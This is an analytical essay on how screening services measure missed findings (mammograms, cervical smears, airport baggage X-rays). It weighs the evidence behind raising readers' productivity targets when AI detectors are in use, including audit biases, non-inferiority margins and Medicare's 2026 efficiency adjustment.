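| One reader | 5,000 | 30 | 36 years | to 47% |
| One site | 30,000 | 180 | 6 years | to 67% |
| England | 1.82 million | 10,920 | 5 weeks | to 78.5% |

A service can't tell from one year's misses whether a reader has become slightly worse, and would probably notice only a very large decline. A site can detect a large fall in sensitivity across all its readers, or a moderate one if it waits several years. Only a national programme can detect a fall of a few percentage points from one year of screening, and it still has to wait for the follow-up. National figures also average over all readers, so if a quarter of them speed up and lose five points each, national sensitivity falls by little more than one point.

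Comparisons need fewer cancers if people read the same cases under both conditions, because the difficulty of the cases is then the same. If readers changed their decision on 15% of cancers when they sped up, about 470 cancers would be enough to detect the five-point fall. Having people read the same cases twice usually requires a test set. The *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022) warns that radiologists perform quite differently on test sets than in the clinic, so the size of the fall might be different in the clinic.

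### Following up people with negative results

England's guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening* (2024), defines the interval cancer rate as the number of invasive interval cancers diagnosed within 36 months divided by the number of women screened. This rate includes cancers missed by people or software, but also cancers that nobody could have seen. Of England's 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, most readers would have detected only about 0.2. If hurried readers doubled these clear misses, the rate would rise only from 3.0 to 3.2 per 1,000. A programme would need about 1.1 million women in each group being compared to detect that rise.

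Reviewing the earlier mammograms shows which cancers screening missed. In England, at least two reviewers examine them independently before seeing the images taken at diagnosis. They class a case as "unsatisfactory" only if all of them would have recalled the woman, and use a milder category if they disagree. The service must record each unsatisfactory case as a safety incident, which gives it some reason to prefer the milder category. But reviewers know that every woman developed cancer, which makes them more inclined to class a case as unsatisfactory.

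The share of cancers counted as missed therefore depends on who reviews the images and what rule they use. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, classed 37 of 119 Swiss interval cancers (31%) as potentially missed. In England, reviewers see some sign of cancer in about 20% of cases.

As in Levman's example, follow-up also leaves out any cancer that readers overlook at one screening and find at the next. Such a cancer makes the later round look more successful.

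### Rechecking negatives

American laboratories can find some misses before disease appears, because federal rules require them to recheck at least 10% of the smears that each screener calls negative, including some from women at higher risk. But the person doing the recheck can overlook the same cells.

Gill (2012) shows in *Automated Cytology Workload* how this can make a poor laboratory look good. Laboratories often report a false-negative proportion, which is the number of misses the recheck finds divided by all the abnormal slides found. The table applies Gill's combinations of sensitivities to a laboratory that has 100 abnormal slides and rechecks every negative.

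| Screening sensitivity | Recheck sensitivity | Actual misses | Misses found | Reported proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 25% | 20 | 5 | 5.9% |
| 70% | 12.5% | 30 | 3.75 | 5.1% |

The laboratory with three times as many misses reports the lowest proportion. Gill mentions another laboratory that rechecked 200,000 smears over three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. He attributes this to poor rechecking rather than perfect screening. He recommends dividing the number of misses found by the sensitivity of the recheck. Laboratories seldom know that sensitivity, but they could measure it by hiding known abnormal slides among those they recheck.

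Rechecking only 10% of the negatives further reduces the number of misses found. Suppose a screener reads 10,000 slides, 500 of them abnormal, and misses 50. The 10% sample would contain about five of those misses. If the recheck caught 30% of them, as estimated from the Indianapolis experiment, it would find one or two. If the screener's misses doubled to 100, it would find about three. But even if the screener's miss rate hadn't changed, the recheck would find three or more about one time in five.

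The low-prevalence effect also affects rechecking. In this example, 5% of the original slides are abnormal, but only about 0.5% of those called negative are, so the person rechecking has even more reason to expect nothing. If the same productivity target covers rechecks, that person will hurry too.

In breast screening, a second reader rechecks every mammogram and reveals some of the first reader's misses within days. A programme that uses software to drop the second reader loses this measure just when it most needs to know how accurate the remaining reader is.

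### Artificial threats and covert tests

Airports can measure misses immediately by creating targets themselves. Software inserts stored images of weapons into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of real bags and records whether officers flag them. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) analysed 1,206,076 of these artificial threats, shown to 728 officers over four years at one European airport. The average officer saw 345 in six months. At that rate, one officer would take about 19 months to see 1,090, while the whole airport would see that many in less than two days.

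Buser compared each officer's hit rates on two random halves of the images to test how consistently the results ranked officers. With about 100 images per officer, reliability was 0.7 out of 1, which is enough for a first indication. She recommends at least 0.8 before the results have consequences for an officer, such as compulsory retraining. By the standard formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per officer.

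Ranking officers is easier than detecting a change in one officer's performance. If an officer finds 85% of the artificial threats, a comparison of two six-month periods would usually reveal a fall to 77%, but could easily miss a fall to 80%. The airport also has to consider hit rates alongside the number of harmless bags searched.

The larger problem is that officers may recognise the fakes. Buser cites a study in which a third of the inserted images looked unrealistic. Suppose officers find 98% of the unrealistic images and 80% of the realistic ones, for an overall hit rate of 86%. If their hit rate on the realistic images fell 10 points to 70%, the overall rate would fall only about 7 points, to 79%. Officers can also memorise the images. The average hit rate at Buser's airport rose over the four years, and she advises replacing some of the library regularly, for instance a tenth each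 year.

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a real weapon or a dummy bomb through the checkpoint. Officers found 79.5% of the objects in 1,194 such tests at the same airport, a lower rate than for the inserted images. Officers who did better with the images also did better in the covert tests, so image results are relevant to detecting real threats, even if they overstate the share that officers find.

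Covert tests are more like the real task, but there are far too few to monitor individual officers. The 474 officers tested had an average of 2.5 tests each in four years. Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 75% requires two groups of tests, and all the tests together would fill only one. The tests' difficulty also depends on which objects the testers choose and how they hide them, so the hit rate may change only because the tests have changed.

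Medical services could hide known cancers among real mammograms, as Evans and colleagues did when they studied prevalence. This tests readers under ordinary conditions, but staff have to keep the invented patients out of the recall system.

### Sampling below a cut-off

When software decides which cases people see, staff can measure its misses by checking a sample of the cases it left out. U.S. Bank sampled transactions left out by its cap on alerts, but stopped the sampling after half of those transactions had led to reports. A sample from just below the cut-off shows whether the cut-off is too strict, but not how many targets have lower scores. To estimate that number, staff also have to sample the lower scores, then divide the number of targets they find in each score range by the share of cases they checked in that range.

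Small samples can give false reassurance. If staff check n cases and find no targets, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. With no targets in a sample of 300, the rate could therefore still be 1%, or 1,000 targets among 100,000 unchecked cases.

The problem is worse in breast screening. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists found only 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. A sample of 1,000 of these mammograms would probably contain no cancers, but finding none wouldn't rule out a rate of 3 per 1,000, which is half the usual prevalence. Staff would have to read about 7,700 cleared mammograms to find one cancer on average.

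### Quicker substitutes

Misses take a long time to count, so managers often watch the recall rate, the rate of abnormal calls or the number of cancers found instead. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* notes that existing studies of AI in screening mainly report such early measures, along with workload, rather than deaths.

The recall rate barely changes when misses increase. With a prevalence of 6 per 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 3%, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75% lowers the recall rate from 3.46% to 3.43%. Any small change in the criterion would hide that drop. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that recalls fell by 20% when a Danish programme introduced AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one, and attributes such differences to the choice of cut-off and how people settle disagreements.

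The rate of abnormal calls is more useful for smears, because more of them are abnormal. But a fall in that rate could mean either more misses or fewer false alarms. When the rate fell in Indianapolis, HPV tests suggested that most of the drop was among women unlikely to have serious disease.

The number of cancers found per 1,000 women follows sensitivity more closely, but it also depends on how many women have cancer. The same five-point fall in sensitivity would lower the number found from 4.8 to 4.5 per 1,000, but so would a drop in prevalence from 6.0 to about 5.6 per 1,000 with no change in the readers. Because the number of women with cancer also varies by chance, a programme would need about 810,000 women in each group to detect the fall in sensitivity from the number of cancers found, over four times as many as it would need if it knew about every cancer.

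### How a detector complicates the count

If a programme used its detector to recheck the negatives, which takes almost no human time, the detector would again miss most of the cancers it missed the first time. A newer version may not find them either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial detector on old mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older one. A programme that tested the upgrade only on cancers its readers had found would have seen a clear improvement, but would not have learned that the new version was no better at finding the cancers they had missed.

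Comparing the detector with radiologists' reports has a similar weakness. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) describes an example audit of software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Experts review the cases where the software and the radiologist disagree. If both classify an X-ray as normal, the audit counts it as a correct negative, even if both missed a collapsed lung.

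Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung, the software and the radiologists each miss 20, and 15 patients are missed by both. The audit would include only the other 85 cases and would put the software's sensitivity at 80 out of 85, or 94%, instead of the true 80%. Now suppose the radiologists begin to rely on the software, so that 18 of their 20 misses are patients the software also missed. The audit would then include 82 cases, and disagreements over these patients would fall from 10 to 4. Automation bias would have raised the software's measured sensitivity to 98%, although the software still missed 20 patients.

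The College suggests a targeted review if disagreements rise, for instance from 3% to 8%. A fall deserves the same attention, because it may mean people have stopped searching on their own. One safeguard is to have some radiologists read a random sample without seeing the software's output, and to follow up with those patients.

Staff also notice a rise in false alarms more readily than a rise in misses. The College describes a breast screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the detector's recall rate, to nearly half of all women. The team noticed and reset the cut-off. If the upgrade had lowered the detector's scores instead, it would have flagged fewer cancers, and staff might first have noticed a lighter workload.

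Inserted tests can also give inaccurate results when officers use a detector. If the software adds a fake weapon after the detector has analysed the bag, the detector can't mark it, and the test measures how well officers search without help. If the detector was trained on the library that supplies the fake images, it will mark the fakes more reliably than real weapons.

### What a non-inferiority margin lets through

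In a non-inferiority trial, the new arrangement passes if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. In MASAI, Gommers and colleagues set the margin at a 20% increase in interval cancers. The group without software had 1.76 per 1,000 women, so a 20% increase would mean 2.11, or about 350 more per million women screened.

MASAI passed with fewer interval cancers in the software group than in the comparison group. The trial had so few interval cancers overall that the upper end of its confidence interval was about a third above its estimate, so the software group needed roughly 11% fewer than the comparison group to meet the margin.

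Suppose a much larger trial found 15% more interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 11% to 19%. It would have shown that the new arrangement misses more cancers, yet the arrangement would still count as non-inferior. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the programme gains in return, not only on the margin.

Small losses can also accumulate. If a programme makes three changes that each raise interval cancers by 10%, the total increase is 33%. Each change could pass a sufficiently large trial against the previous arrangement. To prevent this, the programme would have to keep comparing new arrangements with the original one.

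A margin that sounds small can allow many more false alarms when it applies to specificity. Kelly and colleagues used a margin of 5% to compare Google's software with the first reader, whose specificity was 95.2%. The software did much better than the margin required, but a specificity of about 90% would have been close to passing, with twice as many false alarms as the first reader.

### What current guidance requires

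In the European Society of Breast Imaging's 2025 recommendations, Schiaffino and colleagues say that surveillance is mandatory after AI is introduced. They list recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates as examples of what to monitor. These rates are available fairly quickly, but none of them measures misses, and Schiaffino and colleagues don't specifically ask for monitoring of interval cancers.

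The Royal College's 2026 guidance on imaging software is not specific to screening programmes. It recommends regular audits against a reference standard, ideally tissue results or the patient's final outcome, but accepts the radiologist's report or later scans. It also recommends tracking disagreements between people and software, and checking performance after updates. Departments choose their own sample sizes and the level of error that should prompt action, so a department could follow the guidance with an audit too small to detect a serious fall in sensitivity.

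England has withdrawn its 2021 *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* in favour of an evidence review and a position statement. Its 2024 guidance on interval cancers requires services to identify and review them whether or not AI was used to read the mammograms. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a review of research, recommends regular checks of interval cancer rates, sensitivity and specificity when AI is used.

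## The argument for higher productivity targets, premise by premise

A service has to decide how many cases to expect from each reader even if it can't yet tell whether faster readers miss more findings. Managers and payers can set the pace in several ways, sometimes without specifying a number of cases.

### Ways of setting the pace

| Instrument | What it sets | What happens to a reader after an unusually slow case |
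|---|---|---|
| Daily quota | Cases each person must complete | Has to read other cases faster or stay late |
| Informal expectation | Cases a manager hopes for | Feels similar pressure, without a formal penalty |
| Payment per case | Income from each case | Earns less that hour |
| Turnaround deadline | Time by which each result is due | Has to hurry if a queue has formed |
| Staffing forecast | Posts needed for the expected caseload | Falls behind if the forecast left no slack |
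| Workload limit | Most cases a person may handle | Can stop below the limit |
| Minimum time per case | Shortest acceptable examination | Feels no pressure from this rule |

A manager can turn a workload limit into a productivity target by expecting everyone to reach it. The FDA has warned smear laboratories not to do this. A staffing forecast can have the same effect less visibly, because if it leads to too few posts, staff have to hurry whatever the official policy is.

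Forecasts need a measure of work, and radiology doesn't have a reliable one. Many departments count relative value units (RVUs), which give more weight to a long or difficult scan than to a short one. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* (2025) reports that European hospitals calculate workload very differently, often in ways that make their own workload look as big as possible.

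Counts of this kind also leave out much of the job. *Review of the Irish Radiology Workforce* describes a 2009 survey of Irish public hospitals in which radiologists spent an average of 32% of their time on teaching, meetings, administration and other work outside the count. If reading took up the other 68% and software cut reading time by a third, the software would free about 23% of the day. A hospital that cut a third of its radiologist posts would then be short of staff, and the remaining radiologists would have to hurry.

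### The argument and the need for speed

The argument for asking more of each person has five steps:

1. The detector finds what a human search would have found.
2. People who use it therefore need less time per case.
3. Their judgement is as good at the new pace as at the old one.
4. If misses or false alarms rose, the service would notice and correct the problem.
5. So each person should handle more cases.

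People who make this argument are usually responding to a real shortage of radiologists. At one hospital, the on-call workload for radiologists quadrupled in 15 years, mainly because of CT scans, while the number of on-call staff stayed the same, according to *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (2020). The Irish survey found an average of 57,659 RVUs per full-time radiologist, 28% to 44% above the benchmarks then used in Australia and New Zealand. A department in that position can't protect patients just by refusing to speed up, because unread scans will wait longer as new ones arrive.

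A delay in reading a scan can do as much harm as a missed finding. A blood clot in the lungs is just as dangerous when the scan hasn't been read as when it has been misread, and a cancer keeps growing while the mammogram is waiting to be read.

A small gain in speed can also make waits much shorter when staff are nearly always busy. Suppose three radiologists spend 94% of their time reading, as radiologists did during work hours at the hospital Thompson and colleagues studied. In a standard queue model with random arrivals and reading times, shortening each reading by 5% would roughly halve the average wait. A department with more slack would gain much less, so the case for speed is strongest at busy times and in understaffed services.

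### What the detector finds

Taken literally, the first premise is false, because detectors and people miss different cancers. When readers in Nottingham used a detector, they found a much smaller share of the cancers it had missed than they found without its help. But the total number of cancers found is what matters for a programme, and radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial found more cancers with software despite 44% fewer readings. That result answers the objection well for a programme that copies the trial's arrangement, but it doesn't apply to targets the detector wasn't built to find, such as a knife in a bag that software has checked for explosives.

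Defending the first premise in this way weakens the second. If a radiologist and a detector find more together because each catches some of the other's misses, that gain depends partly on the radiologist searching the areas the detector left unmarked, which is also the easiest part of the work to cut when time is short.

### How much time people need

*Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* (2021) assessed how radiologists' workload would change if hospitals adopted the findings of recent imaging research. More than 86% of the AI studies would have increased it, mostly because of extra processing and interpretation. Fewer than 5% of all the studies, AI or not, would have reduced it.

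Later trials have superseded that result in breast screening, where programmes have had people read fewer mammograms and so cut human readings by more than two fifths. The second premise is therefore well supported if it means that a programme needs fewer readings. It is poorly supported if it means that one person can read more cases in an hour, because the evidence that marks shorten each reading is much weaker.

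### Judgement at a faster pace

People made more errors in most of the experiments that forced them to work faster, including those with smears, bags and CT scans. Defenders of higher targets can fairly object that these experiments were small or artificial. The experiments also often imposed large increases in speed, and they gave people little time to adapt. An increase of a few per cent might do no measurable harm.

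They can also point out that radiologists' workloads have grown for decades without an obvious rise in errors. Raskin, a radiologist and lawyer writing in the American College of Radiology's magazine, the ACR Bulletin (2020), puts the error rate in daily work at about 4% and says it has been relatively stable for 50 years. But when targets are rare, the overall error rate can stay low even if people miss many of them.

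Staff at busy services may become more efficient with practice. In the survey of lung screening staff, those at sites with more scans a week spent less time on each participant (correlation −0.40). *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals* suggests they were more efficient, but the correlation can't show whether they were more skilled or just rushing.

A detector might also make up for some of what hurried readers miss. Suppose a radiologist and a detector each find 75% of cancers, their misses are independent, and the programme recalls a woman if either flags her mammogram. Together they miss about 6 cancers in 100. If hurrying lowers the radiologist's sensitivity to 65%, and the detector flags 75% of the ten additional misses, the pair miss about 9, so the detector makes up for three quarters of the loss. But if the detector flags none of those ten, it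 makes up for none of the loss, and the pair miss about 16.

Radiologists who save time by searching unmarked areas less will be closer to the second outcome. In the baggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, the aid didn't noticeably reduce the harm from a shorter time limit.

Removing normal cases may affect judgement too. *Radiologist burnout* argues that reading many normal scans in an uninterrupted batch helps radiologists remember what normal anatomy looks like. Software that clears those scans removes this practice, but it also makes cancers more common among the remaining scans, which should reduce the tendency to miss targets because they are rare. The review adds that studies have consistently linked higher workloads to burnout, a harm that a trial of a few weeks would be unlikely to show.

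### Noticing and correcting harm

The fourth premise is the weakest for a single hospital. Detecting a five-percentage-point fall in one reader's sensitivity would take decades of routine mammograms, and the programme would still have to wait for interval cancers to appear.

A service can make the fourth premise more plausible by paying for better measurement, such as testing airport screeners with artificial threats or following up results across a whole national screening programme. A manager who relies on this premise should therefore have such a system running before raising the target, and should use it to record misses at the old pace.

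Someone must also be willing to act on the result. U.S. Bank's own tests showed that its caps on alerts were hiding suspicious transactions, and the bank stopped the tests.

### Hours saved per extra miss

A higher target could be worthwhile even if it caused some additional misses, provided the time saved did enough good elsewhere. The rate of exchange is

hours saved per extra miss = hours saved per case ÷ (prevalence × fall in sensitivity).

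If a radiologist cuts the time per mammogram from 1.5 minutes to 1 minute and sensitivity falls by five percentage points, then at a prevalence of 6 per 1,000, the radiologist saves 0.5 ÷ (0.006 × 0.05) = 1,667 minutes, or about 28 hours, for each additional cancer missed.

The table shows how much the exchange rate depends on the circumstances. The first four rows use the same half-minute saving. The row with more false alarms deducts an hour of a radiologist's time for each one, the figure Hovda and colleagues use for each woman called back.

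| Change | Hours saved per extra missed cancer |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls by 5 points | 28 |
| Sensitivity falls by 1 point | 139 |
| Sensitivity falls by 5 points and the false-alarm rate rises by 0.5 points | 11 |
| Sensitivity falls by 5 points after software has cleared 57% of mammograms and 1% of cancers | 12 |
| Nobody reads the mammograms tagged as normal in PRAIM | About 170 |

On these figures, having software clear the safest mammograms saves about six times as much labour per missed cancer as hurrying through all of them. Once those are cleared, hurrying through the rest saves even less labour per missed cancer, because the remaining mammograms contain more than twice as many cancers per 1,000. The PRAIM figure makes clearing look somewhat better than it is, because it counts only the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged mammograms.

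In the original example, a rise of about 0.84 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would create as many hours of clinic work as faster reading saved. If hurried readers instead became stricter and raised fewer false alarms, the saving would be larger.

In general, a faster pace is worthwhile if

V × T > p × S × M + (1 − p) × F × A.

V is the value of an hour of the reader's time, T is the hours saved per case, and p is the prevalence. S is the fall in sensitivity, M is the cost of a miss, F is the rise in the false-alarm rate, and A is the cost of a false alarm.

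Suppose that false alarms don't change and, for illustration, that an hour of a radiologist's time costs $200 and a health service will pay $50,000 for an extra year of healthy life. The 28 hours are then worth about $5,600, so the trade makes sense only if a woman whose cancer is missed loses, on average, less than about six weeks of healthy life.

The hours are worth far more if they go to people who would otherwise wait a long time. In 28 hours at the faster pace, a radiologist could read 1,667 more mammograms and find 7.5 cancers, though the clinic would also need about 57 hours for the additional women called back. Finding those cancers early makes up for one extra miss if the women would otherwise have waited more than about three months, assuming that a missed cancer stays hidden for two years and that harm is proportional to the delay. On these assumptions, a two-week backlog wouldn't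 justify the same loss of sensitivity.

The inequality combines gains and harms that fall on different people. The employer gains the hours saved, while the woman with a missed cancer bears most of the harm and may never learn of the miss. A false alarm causes another woman worry and a clinic visit, which may come out of a different department's budget. A manager who sees only the reading-room budget will therefore set the pace too high.

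The radiologist may be blamed for a missed finding. Raskin describes a Florida case in which a radiologist allegedly missed bleeding around the brain of a man who later died. The family's lawyer obtained a record of the radiologist's keystrokes and calculated that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes 27 seconds on 691 images, or about half a second on each. The parties settled for $2 million. Raskin objects that time per image means little, because radiologists scroll through a scan much as they would watch a film. But he warns that, with no accepted standard for reading time, a lawyer can always find an expert to testify that a radiologist read too quickly.

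### A productivity assumption in Medicare's prices

US Medicare now builds an assumption of rising productivity into the prices it pays doctors. Each service earns a number of RVUs for the doctor's work, and a conversion factor turns those units into dollars. According to the American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2026 MPFS Final Rule* (2025), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) cut the work units by 2.5% from January 2026 for services not priced by time, including the reading of scans. It cut its estimates of how long doctors spend performing these services by the same percentage, and it will repeat this "efficiency adjustment" every three years.

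CMS argues that such services should get quicker over time but that their prices don't reflect this. The prices are based on surveys of doctors run by an American Medical Association committee, and CMS is concerned that few doctors respond, that those who do may be biased, and that the committee rarely reviews most services. The agency also says that prices have long overvalued some procedures and undervalued slower work such as primary care, as quoted in Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation*. CMS exempted services new in 2026 because doctors have had no time to get faster at them.

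CMS got the 2.5% by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in its index of medical practice costs, according to McDermott+'s *A Halloween “treat”*. That adjustment reflects productivity in the wider economy, not timings of radiologists, so the cut is the same whether a radiologist has excellent software or none. The American Medical Association counts more than 7,000 affected services, or 95% of those that doctors provide, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment*.

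In AuntMinnie's *Imaging societies sound off on CMS MPFS final rule for 2026*, Gregory Nicola, who chairs the college's economics commission, said that the growing number of images in each study and more demanding reports outweigh any efficiencies. He also warned that the cut could reduce access to mammography and lung screening. Radiologists have an obvious financial interest in this argument, but there is a gap in the agency's reasoning, because software can make each image quicker to read while the whole study takes as long as before. CMS has said it will consider data on how technology affects particular services.

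A lower price per scan can have the same effect as a quota. Nicola and Nicola, writing for the college, expect practices to need more RVUs or greater efficiency to break even. To earn the same number of work units after the cut, a radiologist would have to read 2.6% more scans, or about 41 mammograms an hour instead of 40. Four cuts of that size, the last in 2035, would require 10.7% more, or about 44 an hour. Some doctors might respond to lower prices by reading fewer scans instead. CMS criticised payment per service for rewarding volume when it announced the 2027 rules.

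The pressure has been mild so far because the conversion factor rose by 3.26% for most doctors in 2026, which more than offset the cut in work units. But most of that rise was temporary. The final rule for 2027, issued on 4 November 2026, lowers payment rates for most doctors by an average of 2.31%, mainly because the extra money from Congress runs out, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026).

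The July proposal for that rule kept the efficiency adjustment on its three-year cycle and refined only a few codes (American College of Radiology, *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule*, 2026). The next cut would come in 2029. With the 2026 cut still in place, the work part of an affected fee would be about 1.6% lower in 2027 than in 2025, before inflation.

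### Minimum times in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy guidelines, by contrast, set a minimum time. Doctors search the bowel mainly while withdrawing the camera, and American specialist societies long recommended that withdrawal take at least six minutes on average in examinations where nothing is removed. Barclay and colleagues provided the best-known evidence in 2006, from 12 doctors in one practice. Doctors who averaged at least six minutes found growths in 28% of the people they screened, compared with 12% for the faster doctors.

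That comparison has the same weakness as studies of naturally fast and slow radiologists, because careful doctors may both take longer and search better. A later Chinese trial (Zhao and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this by randomly assigning patients to a six-minute or nine-minute withdrawal. Doctors found adenomas in 27% of the six-minute group and 37% of the nine-minute group, so the extra time itself seems to help.

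The American societies raised the minimum inspection time to eight minutes in 2024, three years after the FDA authorised the first detection software for colonoscopy. In a 2023 analysis of 21 randomised trials, Hassan and colleagues found that doctors using such software detected adenomas in more patients and spent about half a minute longer on the inspection.

A minimum time suits colonoscopy better than mammography. The doctor has to move the camera past the whole lining of the bowel to check it. A radiologist has the whole mammogram on the screen from the start, and an expert may recognise a normal one in seconds.

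### Limits and targets without good evidence

In their 2022 review in *Radiology*, Alexander and colleagues oppose limits on workload or reading speed until there is better evidence. Small experiments suggest that radiologists make more errors when hurried, but they don't show how much accuracy falls with each increase in pace. Any limit would therefore be arbitrary and might be no better than letting radiologists regulate themselves. A limit that was too low would also leave scans unread in an understaffed hospital and hold back radiologists who read quickly and well.

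The same gap in the evidence counts against raising a target. A manager who asks for 20% more cases also chooses a number without knowing its effect on accuracy, and overrides the pace radiologists would choose for themselves. Anyone who rejects a limit of 50 scans a day as arbitrary should ask for the same evidence before accepting a quota of 60.

A limit that is too low is easier to correct than a quota that is too high, because staff can see the queue growing within days. The additional misses from a high quota may take years to appear and may never be traced to it. This favours caution about targets where the queue is short. Where patients are already waiting months, keeping the current pace does known harm, and a small, closely measured increase may be the better risk.

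Alexander and colleagues call for experiments that measure how each radiologist's errors change with viewing speed, the number of scans in a shift and the length of the shift. Researchers would need to run these experiments both with and without a detector to test the argument for higher targets, because that argument depends on the detector changing the result.
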